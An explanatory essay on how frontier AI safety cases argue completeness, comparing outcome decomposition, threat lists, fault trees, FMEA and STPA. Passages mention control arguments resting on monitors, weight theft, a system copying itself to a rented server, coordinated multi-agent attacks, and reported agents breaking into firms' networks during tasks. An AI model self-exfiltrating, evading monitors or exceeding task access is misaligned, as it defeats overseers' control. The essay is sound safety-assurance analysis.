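# Splitting outcomes or listing threats: how an AI safety case can claim to cover every threat

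## What it means for a safety case to be complete

A safety case is a document that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should accept a system as safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The system's developer writes it, usually before a large decision such as whether to license a reactor or release a product. Reviewers look for faults in it, and then a regulator or the company's board decides. The burden of proof lies with the developer. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) assume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is not.

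Safety cases come from British industry. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces them to 1965, when the nuclear industry adopted them in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Regulators in these industries set goals and left firms to work out how to meet them. Critics say nobody has robust evidence that the approach works, and the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise.

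Safety cases have only recently been applied to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In 2024 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both mentioned safety cases in their plans for highly capable models. These models have no fixed purpose, and Buhl and colleagues think it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario one by one. So a developer needs a reason to believe that the particular points in the case together show that the model is safe overall.

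A developer can argue in two main ways that a safety case covers every threat. One is to define a set of unacceptable outcomes and split each into narrower claims that are meant to leave nothing out. The other is to list threat models, which are descriptions of how a particular actor or system could cause a particular harm, and answer them one by one. Both depend on a completeness claim, which is the claim that the sub-claims together cover every way the overall claim could be false.

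### The argument as a tree

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s, a rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal". A parallelogram holds a "strategy", the reasoning that links a goal to the sub-goals beneath it. A circle at the bottom holds a "solution", a reference to a piece of evidence. Smaller shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications.

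The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the reference document for the notation, uses a factory press as an example. The top goal is that the press is acceptably safe to operate at one named plant. One strategy addresses "all identified operating hazards", and lists three: the plunger can trap the operator's hands, the drive machinery can trap the hands, and the drive machinery can trap the upper body. Another strategy covers compliance with regulations and standards. The hazard of hands in the drive machinery is addressed by a claim that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts, which an inspection report eventually supports.

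Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) produces much the same tree, but uses "claim" for goal and "argument" for strategy. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists five standard building blocks for CAE, including decomposition, which divides some aspect of a claim into parts. The author of a case can also attach a "side claim" to a step, stating why the sub-claims are enough to support the claim above. The paper notes that outlines often omit side claims for brevity, though a real case would need them. In a decomposition, the completeness claim belongs in the side claim.

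### Four kinds of argument, and the gaps between them

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts a frontier AI developer's possible arguments into four kinds. With an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers. With a control argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm with particular safeguards, such as monitoring, in place. With a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause the harm but claims that it reliably behaves as intended. With a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision-makers.

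Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these kinds of argument in roughly that order as systems grow more powerful. A model does not become dangerous in every field at once, so one safety case is likely to combine several kinds, each of which holds under different conditions. Suppose a developer uses an inability argument for biological weapons and a control argument for cyberattacks, and the control argument depends on monitors that run on the company's servers. If someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and runs it elsewhere, the inability argument still holds but the control argument no longer does, even though both were sound when the developer wrote them. Clymer and colleagues include a claim about weight theft in their example case, but a developer who worked threat by threat could easily leave it out, because stealing the weights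 is not itself an attack on a power grid.

Some harms have little to do with dangerous capabilities. Buhl and colleagues mention system failure in high-risk contexts and the diffuse effects of widespread use. A model far too weak to help with a weapon can still recommend the wrong drug dose in a hospital, so a developer could establish every inability claim in the safety case without addressing that risk.

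### Every part true and the whole false

In the press example, the cage could be sound and all three trapping hazards under control, and the die could still shatter and throw a piece of steel across the workshop. Every claim about a listed hazard would be true, but the press would not be safe. No inspection of the cage could reveal the problem, because the fault lies in the unstated claim that there are no other hazards.

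Completeness is therefore a property of the step between the sub-claims and the parent claim. If the sub-claims are C₁ to Cₙ and the parent is P, the step is sound when

(C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ) implies P.

Evidence for C₁ does not show that the subclaims imply the top claim. Murphy et al. (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, formally separate the two requirements. One can infer the top goal if the evidence is adequate for every goal it supports and every strategy is a sound refinement. In their small example, the step cannot fail, because if event a precedes event c, and c precedes b, then a precedes b. Few steps in a real safety case are this certain. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) infers from the international standard ISO/IEC 15026 that the validity of the conclusion "remains undefined" when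 nobody states a justification for the step.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call a step deductive if the sub-claims guarantee the parent claim and inductive if they only support it strongly. When a step runs through a list of hazards or components, they hold that treating it as deductive requires evidence that the list is complete and that the claim distributes over it, meaning that what is true of each item is true of the whole. The second condition is easy to overlook. Clymer and colleagues describe AI systems that could not develop a bioweapon individually but might manage it in large numbers by sharing insights. A developer could test every system individually and still be wrong about what they can do together.

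Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of the argument to be as deductive as possible. When a draft falls short, they suggest that software insert an unsupported side claim reading "something missing here" to keep the gap visible. SCSC's standard is less strict. It treats assurance arguments as generally inductive and asks reviewers to judge "coverage", for instance whether a conclusion about all hazards rests on evidence about only some of them. Its introduction includes an example argument from the elimination of all hazards, with the attached assumption that "All credible hazards have been identified". The standard defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", so the notation is open about the lack of support, but it lets the claim that the argument most depends on go without evidence.

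### Exhaustive by logic, or as far as anyone knows

Some lists are exhaustive by definition. Every outcome is either A or not A, so no discovery can add a third option. Clymer and colleagues use this type of split when they separate harms that one AI subsystem causes without meaningful help from others and harms that subsystems cause together. They also list strategies that many AI systems might pursue together, such as launching simultaneous attacks or threatening to disable infrastructure, but they say that this list "is not comprehensive". A list of the strategies someone has thought of can only be assumed to be exhaustive, and that assumption is only as reliable as the search behind it.

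The wording of real safety cases often blurs the difference. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use a template whose top claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Its two sub-claims are that the system would not help threat actors who use conventional cyberattacks, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. Dividing attacks into conventional and novel looks like a split into A and not A. But the sub-claim about conventional attacks covers only help to threat actors, while the parent claim covers cyber risk in general. If "threat actors" means people, neither sub-claim covers an AI system that carries out a conventional attack with no person behind it. The omission is understandable, because the template addresses misuse, but a split is exhaustive by logic only when it divides exactly what the parent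 claim is about.

A drawback of a clean logical split is that the developer must somehow support a sub-claim that covers every novel attack anyone might devise.

### Working down from harms and up from parts

Engineers faced this problem long before AI, and two of their standard tools approach it from opposite directions. Fault tree analysis starts from a bad event, say the plunger crushing a hand, and works down through what would have to happen to cause it. A hand must be under the plunger, and the plunger must descend, which happens if the operator triggers it, the clutch sticks, or the electronics send a false signal. The analyst continues until the tree reaches events with known failure rates, then combines those rates through the tree's "and" and "or" gates to get a figure for the top event. SCSC's sample claim from a fault tree is a hazardous failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour.

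Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works up from the parts. The analyst lists the ways each part can fail and traces what each failure would do to the machine. For example, if the clutch sticks, the plunger may come down a second time. A variant called FMECA also ranks failures by how critical they are. SCSC's sample claim for FMECA is that the analysts identified "no catastrophic single failures".

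Neither tool guarantees completeness. The "and" at the top of the fault tree is close to a matter of logic, but the "or" below it lists only the causes the analyst knows about, and a harm that nobody has imagined gets no tree. If one power surge both sticks the clutch and disables the guard, an analyst who multiplies the two failure rates as if they were independent will greatly underestimate the chance that both fail. FMEA can ensure that every part has a row, but the failure modes in each row still come from experience. Because the analyst usually considers failures one at a time, FMEA can also miss a harm that needs two together. It has no row for a harm that occurs while every part works as designed. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that examines who controls what in a system, is meant to find such harms.

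FMEA is also awkward to apply to a language model, because the model's parts are billions of weights and it is hard to say what it would mean for one of them to fail. Clymer and colleagues base their six-step framework on FMEA, but they begin from unacceptable outcomes, as in fault tree analysis, and the parts they analyze are groups of AI systems, people and other software.

### What a list of threats leaves to prove

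A developer who sets a numerical threshold can put a figure on the gap. Take some unacceptable outcome during a fixed period of deployment. If it happens, it happens by a route on the developer's list or by a route that is not on it. Call all the unlisted routes the remainder. Then

P(harm) ≤ P(threat 1) + P(threat 2) + … + P(threat n) + P(remainder),

where P(threat i) is the probability that the harm comes about through threat i, and P(remainder) is the probability that it comes about by an unlisted route. Mathematicians call this the union bound. It holds whether or not the threats are independent, because adding the probabilities may count an overlap twice but never leaves a case out.

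Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Suppose a developer lists six threats and shows that each has a probability of at most 0.01%. Together they could contribute up to 0.06%, so the developer must still show that the combined probability of all unlisted threats is below 0.04%. Assuming the six threats are independent would lower their total only to 0.059985%. The table gives the same calculation for other lists.

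| Listed threats | Limit on each | Used by the list | Left for the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| 6 | 0.001% | 0.006% | 0.094% |
| 8 | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.10% | nothing |

Making the limit on each listed threat ten times tighter raises the allowance for unlisted threats from 0.04% to 0.094%, but it gives no reason to think that their probability is that low. Adding threats to the list without tightening the limits shrinks the allowance. That would be fair if each addition reduced the probability of the unlisted threats by a matching amount, but the developer has no way to measure the reduction. A stricter threshold is harder for the total to meet. Buhl and colleagues sketch an objective under which a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people is already unacceptable, so the combined probability of such an event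 from listed and unlisted threats would have to be lower than that.

The developer can at least test for a listed threat by building a task that resembles it and having a red team (people who play the attacker) try to succeed, but it can't build such a task for the 0.04%.

Doubt about the argument must also be divided among its parts. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the cyber case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and calculated that being 95% sure of the whole requires being about 99.3% sure of each, because 5% of doubt shared equally among seven components leaves about 0.7% for each. They thought such confidence would be very hard to reach, particularly for judgements about the future. If a developer adds the completeness claim as an eighth component and still shares the doubt equally, the developer must be about 99.4% sure that the list has no gap that matters.

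## The argument for splitting unacceptable outcomes

A developer who lists threats cannot test for one that nobody has thought of. Starting from the harm may avoid this problem. If the developer splits each unacceptable outcome into an exhaustive set of cases, every route to harm falls under at least one of them, even a route that nobody has imagined. Buhl and colleagues also hold that a safety case must be about outcomes, and that a developer cannot substitute a claim that it followed a design standard or used the best available tests.

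### Fewer harms than routes

A person who wants to black out a city could send a phishing email, exploit a flaw in a control system, bribe an engineer or use a method nobody has invented yet. All of these methods lead to the same harm, so one claim, that the model will not contribute to a city-wide blackout, covers them all. The developer still has to support that claim, but can state it without knowing every method.

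*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts judged how severe each risk could be in ten areas of harm, which range from physical harm and financial loss to privacy and democratic norms. These numbers are weak evidence that there are fewer kinds of harm than threats, because both depend on how finely someone sorts the items. But dividing the threats more finely need not lengthen the list of harms. Weaponization, which the experts placed among the most severe risks, could be split into hundreds of specific attacks, and each would still do its damage in one or more of the same ten areas.

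The list of harms should also last longer than a list of threats. Clymer and colleagues expect users of a deployed system to find new jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. A new jailbreak can invalidate the evidence for a claim, and the developer must then test again. It may also require a new entry in a list of threats, but the harm it makes possible is already in the tree.

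A third advantage is that a reviewer can see some gaps without being an expert in attacks. Barrett and colleagues discuss defeaters, which are reasons that would undermine a step in the argument if they were true. They suggest that one defeater for their own cyber fragment is that it might consider only monetary harms. A reviewer who knows nothing about hacking could raise this objection by asking what else a cyberattack can damage. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) criticize the usual practice for selective testing, undocumented assumptions and, often, no serious attempt to assess the set of pathways to harm. By contrast with the cyber fragment, a handful of test results doesn't show a reviewer which pathways the developer considered and dismissed.

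The tree also shows which work the developer has put off. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns an AI agent that does research. It separates harm through the agent's outputs from harm by other means, then divides the outputs into legitimate ones (papers) and illegitimate ones (malicious code). Of the three resulting threat models, the sketch addresses only sabotage through papers, so readers can see that the other two still need an argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) explicitly labels such branches "out-of-scope claims". In the debate sketch, every output is either legitimate or illegitimate, but "papers" and "malicious code" cover every output only if the agent produces nothing else.

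### The six steps of Clymer and colleagues

The best-known AI safety method that starts from outcomes is the six-step framework of Clymer and colleagues. In step one, the developer describes what it wants to deploy and where. Clymer and colleagues call the collection of AI models, other software and people the "macrosystem". OpenAI's macrosystem would include millions of running copies of GPT-4 and the contractors who review flagged outputs. The deployment decision might be to give 1,000 volunteers access through a chat window.

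In step two, the developer turns the abstract claim that the macrosystem "won't cause a catastrophe" into narrower claims that specific outcomes will not occur, such as the weights leaving the server or AI systems developing weapons of mass destruction. The developer then uses the rest of the safety case to argue for these narrower claims.

The claim about weights covers an event that does no direct harm, but including it saves work. Control arguments fail once the weights are elsewhere, so the developer would then have to consider everything a thief or an escaped system might do. If the developer treats the weights leaving as unacceptable in itself, it only has to argue about that one early event. The claim may be stricter than necessary, since a stolen copy of a weak model might be harmless.

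In step three, the developer justifies assumptions that do not depend on how the AI behaves, for example that outside companies with permission to retrain a model will follow the terms of service. In step four, the developer divides the macrosystem into subsystems small enough to study, such as one copy of a model and the watchdog models that check its outputs.

Step five concerns subsystems that act alone. The simplest model gives each of n subsystems the same independent probability p of causing an unacceptable outcome, so that the overall risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a million subsystems, p would have to be about one in a billion to keep the total at 0.1%. Clymer and colleagues reject this model, partly because developers react to failed attempts. They consider AI systems that act with no malicious user, and a developer that withdraws all its systems once it catches one competent attempt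 at catastrophe. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s, that the developer catches it with probability c, and that attempts are independent. The chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is then

s / (s + c).

If s is 0.1% and c is 20%, the result is about 0.5%. If the developer can also show that the chance of any competent attempt during the deployment is at most 10%, the risk falls to about 0.05%. Real attempts are not independent, because a system that fails unnoticed may learn how the controls work. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest allowing the system some practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

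Step six covers harm that subsystems cause together. One reader of Clymer's announcement, *New report safety cases for AI*, found the description of these group risks unconvincing and suggested covering them in the arguments about trustworthiness. Clymer replied that a developer assessing a single subsystem asks whether one misaligned model would be bad, while a developer assessing the whole population asks whether it would be bad if 1% of the models were misaligned. He added that some group risks depend on what models can do together, not on whether they are trustworthy.

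The influence of FMEA is clearest in steps four to six, where developers analyze the system part by part. They must also identify how subsystems could bring about each outcome, and for groups of systems Clymer and colleagues offer only an open-ended list. So the outcome tree just postpones the listing of threats, and any completeness the framework has must come from step two.

### Is the published split exhaustive?

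Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as large-scale devastation of a specified severity, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Suppose the weights never leave the server and no AI system develops a weapon of mass destruction, so both sub-claims are true. An AI system could still break into a power grid's controls from the company's own servers and cause billions of dollars in damage, which would make the parent claim false.

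That is not a refutation, because the two sub-claims are only examples, and the sentence that introduces them ends in "etc." But the claim to completeness then depends on what the "etc." covers. The fuller account of step two describes its tree as "an example of a high-level decomposition" and says that the process should generate a list of unacceptable outcomes, but it gives no argument that the list covers every catastrophe.

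One level down, the gaps are easier to close. The claim that all weights will remain on the company's servers divides into further claims, one of which is that external actors will not steal the weights without meaningful assistance from AI systems. Each qualification in that wording creates a case that some other claim must cover. "External" leaves out employees. "Without meaningful assistance" leaves out a theft in which an AI system helps. "Steal" leaves out the engineer who uploads the wrong file to a public site. A developer can cover all of these with two questions, which divide the ways that weights can leave into three:

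- AI systems meaningfully contribute to the departure, whether they act alone or help a thief.
- AI systems do not contribute, and an outsider takes the weights.
- AI systems do not contribute, and no outsider takes the weights.

The published claim about external actors is the second of these. The third contains the dishonest employee, the careless engineer and anything else that fits neither of the first two. The split includes the careless engineer even if nobody thought of him in advance, but somebody still has to find evidence that covers him.

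### Four cells from two questions

The same technique works at the top of the tree. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The case separates a "product-code" pathway to harm from a "non-product" one, so any harm that does not run through product code belongs in the second pathway. Each step also has a "warrant", which serves as a side claim and states what the step depends on.

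For a general-purpose model, two yes-or-no questions are enough to make a small split of this kind. If the unacceptable outcome had happened and the model had contributed to it, an investigator could ask whether a person intended the harm and whether the weights had left the developer's control.

Intent is a familiar way to sort AI risks, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses it as one of seven dimensions to describe six catastrophic risks. Both questions need precise wording so that every case falls into exactly one category. The answer to the first is yes only if some person meant to cause the unacceptable outcome itself. If a burglar tries to steal data and blacks out a hospital by mistake, the answer is no. The answer to the second is yes if any copy of the model that contributed to the harm was running outside the developer's control,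 even if other copies were not.

| Does a person intend the harm? | Have the weights left? | Example | Evidence the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A customer uses the chat service to plan a poisoning | Tests in which the model cannot help, or in which skilled attackers fail to get past the safeguards |
| Yes | Yes | A thief removes the safeguards and plans the same poisoning | Tests in which the model cannot help even after retraining, or audits of security against theft |
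| No | No | Agents break into another firm's network during a permitted task | Tests of how the agents behave, limits on what they can reach, and records from monitoring |
| No | Yes | A system copies itself to a rented server and goes on running | Tests of whether it can copy itself and survive, and audits of security |

A single well-supported claim, that the weights stay under the developer's control, would rule out every outcome in both cells where the weights have left. It would cover unforeseen harms as well as foreseen ones, because what a thief would have done with the weights doesn't matter if he never gets them. This is the strongest argument for splitting outcomes, and no list of things a thief might do could cover as much.

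A developer that publishes its weights cannot use this claim, because for an open model the answer to the second question is always yes. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an October 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says that retraining an open model to remove its safeguards or improve its harmful abilities costs a few thousand dollars at most. He says that a search of the model-sharing site Hugging Face finds 15,000 models that people have "uncensored". For a powerful open model, almost the only argument left to the developer is an inability argument that still holds after retraining.

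If the weights have not left the developer, two cells remain, one for intended harm and one for unintended harm. When a person intends the harm, the developer can assume a skilled and determined attacker and ask what that attacker would try. The attacker may still find something new, but testers have a goal to work towards. When nobody intends the harm, there is no plan to reconstruct, so this cell holds most of the unforeseen cases. It contains wrong drug doses, the slow effects of widespread use, groups of agents that do together what none would do alone, and any other unintended harm. It is a sizeable category with real examples. According to the Harvard Gazette, AI agents belonging to four companies (Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI) broke into hundreds of systems run by American and Australian firms and public bodies in 2026. Those breaches belong in this cell if the companies still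 held the weights and nobody had meant the agents to do it.

The split changes the arithmetic of the remainder too. A list of threats needs an extra term for everything unlisted. The four cells need none, because

P(harm) = P(cell 1) + P(cell 2) + P(cell 3) + P(cell 4).

With a limit of 0.1% shared equally, each cell may contribute at most 0.025%. Suppose that the accidents a developer can name in the third cell account for 0.015%. Everything it cannot name in that cell may then contribute at most 0.010%. The developer still cannot say what those threats are, but it knows they would occur on systems it runs, where it can keep records and shut things down. An inequality for a list does not show where the unlisted threats are.

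Engineers of driverless cars use a more direct version. *The missing link* (2021) sets out a safety case for crashes that a car causes by misperceiving its surroundings. It sorts these crashes by identified patterns of misperception and adds a separate claim for all crashes that fit none of them. That last claim makes the split exhaustive by definition, but it describes the crashes it covers only as not fitting the other categories. The third cell is slightly more informative, since it specifies where the weights are and that no attacker is involved.

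### Somebody has to choose the outcomes

An exhaustive split can still cover too little if the person who wrote the top claim left a harm out of it. The four cells have this weakness too, because they sort only the outcomes that the developer has decided are unacceptable.

Companies do leave harms out. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), from the academic Andrew Maynard's newsletter *Future of Being Human*, compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. His clearest example is persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion on a scale from low to critical, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy and weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The second version, in April 2025, dropped persuasion. OpenAI explained that such risks did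 not suit a framework for preventing severe harm, which it now defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in response to legal requirements in California and the European Union, and the subject returned under the name "harmful manipulation". Maynard sees little evidence that the risk had suddenly grown in the meantime, but regulators had begun to influence the company's list of risks. He calls the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it the "safety differential".

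Maynard infers that four filters determine which risks remain in documents that companies write for themselves: whether a risk is measurable, how severe it is, whether an auditor can check it, and how much addressing it would hurt the company competitively. The filters are his interpretation, and the paper is a preprint that he rewrote from a draft produced with Fable 5, a model made by one of the companies he studies. The history of the persuasion category depends much less on his judgement, because the documents are public and dated.

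That history weakens two of the advantages claimed for outcomes. The list is supposed to be stable, but OpenAI's changed twice in 29 months. Neither change followed the invention of a new attack. More seriously, the tree is supposed to make gaps visible, but it does so only when the top claim is broad enough to cover what is missing. A reviewer who compared a safety case with OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm would have found no branch missing, because the definition had removed the branch.

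The objection applies equally to developers who list threats, since they also decide which harms are worth listing. But it is more serious for an outcome tree, because completeness is the tree's main advantage.

### What a legal threshold settles and leaves out

One reply is that the developer no longer chooses the boundary alone. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks that address catastrophic risk. Casper's research team, which studied how AI might enable a major terrorist attack, set its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. He told the Harvard Gazette that the team chose these figures because certain frontier AI laws use some of them to define a "critical incident" or "critical risk". A developer that puts such a threshold at the top of its tree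 can at least say that it did not draw the boundary to suit itself.

| Source of the definition | Deaths or injuries | Financial damage | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues (examples) | Thousands of deaths | Billions of dollars | None mentioned |
| Buhl and colleagues (examples) | Tens of thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars, including environmental damage | Serious disruption of the social and political order |
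| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
| Casper's team, matching some laws | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than a billion dollars | None |

The reply is persuasive about severity. An attack that killed 500 people and did $20 billion of damage would fall below the threshold in OpenAI's definition but far above the one that Casper's team used. A developer who switched from OpenAI's definition to the team's would have to argue about many more events.

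The reply is much weaker on the kind of harm. Of the ten areas in the MIT survey, a threshold of deaths or damage fits five reasonably well: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss and, if it can be priced, the environment. It doesn't obviously cover toxic content, differential treatment, civil rights, democratic norms or privacy. Persuasion would have done no better under such a threshold than it did at OpenAI in 2025, which suggests that its return had more to do with other legal requirements than with casualty counts.

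A threshold that applies to each incident also misses harm that accumulates across incidents. If a model's bad medical advice led to 1,000 incidents with ten deaths in each, 10,000 people would die and no incident would come near the threshold of 50. Clymer and colleagues also define cause so that a catastrophe counts only if it would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of the AI systems, which makes it hard to count catastrophes in which AI was one influence among many.

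Even people who begin with a wide definition may narrow it as they work. Buhl and colleagues use a definition of catastrophic risk that includes disruption of the social and political order, but the sample objective in their sketch of a safety case counts only events with at least 1,000 fatalities. The sketch is only an illustration, but a real developer would be tempted to do the same, because a number of deaths gives the argument something definite to prove.

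A developer could instead put the wider definition at the top. The two questions would work as before, and an influence operation run through the company's own service would go in the first cell. Finding evidence for that cell would be difficult. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and less developed than its work on other risks.

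## The argument for analysing who controls what

A developer that has split its unacceptable outcomes into cases still has to work out how each outcome could happen. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for doing this. The analyst starts from harms, as in an outcome tree, then draws a diagram of who gives orders to whom and asks how each order could lead to harm.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method to engineers who want to use it. Nancy Leveson is a professor at MIT, where she supervised John Thomas's doctoral thesis.

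### Harm without a broken part

Leveson and Thomas begin with accidents in which every part did what its designers intended. In Washington state, a car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When ferries carried these cars with their engines off, the devices disabled them. Nobody could drive the cars off, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

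The Mars Polar Lander crashed for a similar reason. Its software was meant to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the landing legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. This was normal behaviour, but the software's requirements did not mention it, so the engines shut down while the spacecraft was 40 metres above the surface.

An engineer using FMEA would have listed the ways the sensors, the software and the engines could fail, but none of these parts failed. Studying parts one at a time works when each part behaves the same alone as in the whole and the parts do not affect one another through feedback. Leveson and Thomas accept that these conditions held closely enough for older electromechanical systems, but argue that they no longer hold because software lets engineers connect parts in more ways than they can foresee.

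Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, criticises fault trees for a different reason. The analyst has little guidance for finding the causes at each level, no way to check that none is missing, and no rule for when to stop. In one of his examples, analysts drew a tree for a real aircraft collision-avoidance system that included the case where no alert appears and the case where the air traffic controller takes the alert for a false alarm, but left out the case where the alert appears and the controller does not notice it. These criticisms are fair, and they also apply to STPA.

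### The four steps

In the first step, the analyst lists losses and hazards. A loss is anything the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death, a leak of sensitive information or damage to a reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. The distinction separates what engineers can control from what they can't. Whether a nuclear accident kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest town, which the plant's engineers can't control. They can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. Negating a hazard gives a constraint, in this case that the plant must not release radioactive material.

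In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure. Controllers can be people, teams or programs. Arrows pointing down represent commands, and arrows pointing up represent feedback. In an aircraft, the pilots command an automatic brake controller, which commands the brakes and receives readings of wheel speed. Each controller has a "process model", meaning its beliefs about whatever it controls. A downward arrow shows only that a controller can send a command, which may not be obeyed.

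In the third step, the analyst checks each command in the diagram for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some context. There are four types, including a command that the controller fails to give.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example from automatic braking |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The controller does not brake while the aircraft rolls along the runway after landing |
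| The controller gives the command, and that causes a hazard | The controller brakes during a normal takeoff |
| The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller brakes too long after touchdown |
| The controller stops the command too soon or continues it too long | The controller releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

The analyst ignores safeguards at this stage. The pilots could brake by hand if the automatic controller did nothing, but the analyst still enters the missing command in the table, because in the worst case they might not react in time.

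The fourth step is to identify loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would act unsafely or why the system would not carry out a safe command properly. For example, during anti-skid operation the wheel-speed reading can drop to zero for a moment. The brake controller then treats the aircraft as stopped and does not brake, even though, again, nothing has broken.

### Which steps are complete

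Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". A controller either gives a command or does not. If it does not, any resulting hazard belongs to the first type. If it does, giving the command at all may be wrong in that context, or the amount or direction may be wrong, and both belong to the second type. If the command itself is right, only its timing or its duration can still be wrong, and these are the third and fourth types.

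The four types cover every way a single command can be wrong, but not every context in which it is wrong. An analyst at the car rental company who used them would have had to ask when disabling a moving car could cause a hazard. That is the right question, but to answer it fully the analyst would still have had to think of a ferry.

Thomas (2012) described STPA as "ad-hoc" until then and tried to close this gap by giving it a formal structure. In his MIT thesis, Thomas (2013) breaks each context into variables and values and sets them out in tables. Suppose the controller of a train door tracks whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency. Three yes-or-no variables make eight contexts, and the analyst can check whether opening the door is dangerous in each one. A related framework, *FSTPA-I*, formalises this step so that tools could automate it,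 but an engineer must still supply the variables, their possible values, the timing of the commands and the safety constraints. The table is therefore complete only for the variables in it. If nobody included which side the platform is on, no row covers the doors opening on the wrong side. A language model is harder to analyse this way because the relevant context includes anything a user might type.

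Loss scenarios are even more open. The handbook's lists of possible causes often end in "Etc." In a later set of slides, Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, asks whether analysts can bring the rigour of the third step to the fourth. He sorts loss scenarios into four classes:

- The controller received correct information and still acted unsafely.
- The controller acted unsafely because its information did not show the true situation.
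- The controller acted safely, but the process it controls did not receive the command as sent.
- The process received the right command, or rightly received none, and behaved unsafely anyway.

These four classes cover every case within a single loop of command and feedback. If the controller acted unsafely, its information was either adequate or inadequate. If it did not, the fault lies either between the controller and the process or in the process itself. Combining the four classes with the four types of unsafe control action gives 16 broad scenarios for every command. But the analyst must then fill in the specific causes of each scenario, and Thomas's lists of these causes are open-ended, finishing with "Etc."

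Thomas reports that in every trial the new approach found loss scenarios that people had previously overlooked. This is evidence for the new approach, but it also means that earlier analyses had gaps the analysts did not know about. He writes that the formal structure "can enable" mathematical proofs of coverage, which expresses a hope for the method rather than a proof.

He does offer something like a stopping rule. The analyst looks for a design change that deals with a whole broad scenario and works out the detailed causes only if there isn't one. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) keeps the same four classes and pairs refined scenarios with refined solutions. A solution that removes a whole class also removes the causes in it that nobody has thought of, and the claim that a model's weights stay under the developer's control has the same advantage.

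| Step | What the analyst can still miss | Complete by construction? |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | A harm, or a state that leads to one | No |
| Control structure | A controller, a command or a link | No |
| Unsafe control actions | A context in which a command is unsafe | Yes for the four types, no for the contexts |
| Loss scenarios | A specific cause | Yes for the four classes within one loop, no for the causes |

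Elsewhere in the handbook, Leveson and Thomas make the broader claim that STPA includes software and human operators, "ensuring that the hazard analysis includes all potential causal factors in losses". Including people and software widens the search, but it can't ensure that the analysis includes every factor. They advise analysts to revisit the list of hazards, and accept that a control structure may start out incomplete.

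### A research agent inside an AI company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a frontier AI system. Mylius noted that AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasting but described no systematic way to identify hazards. He argued that without one, a developer cannot be highly certain that its safety case covers every significant risk.

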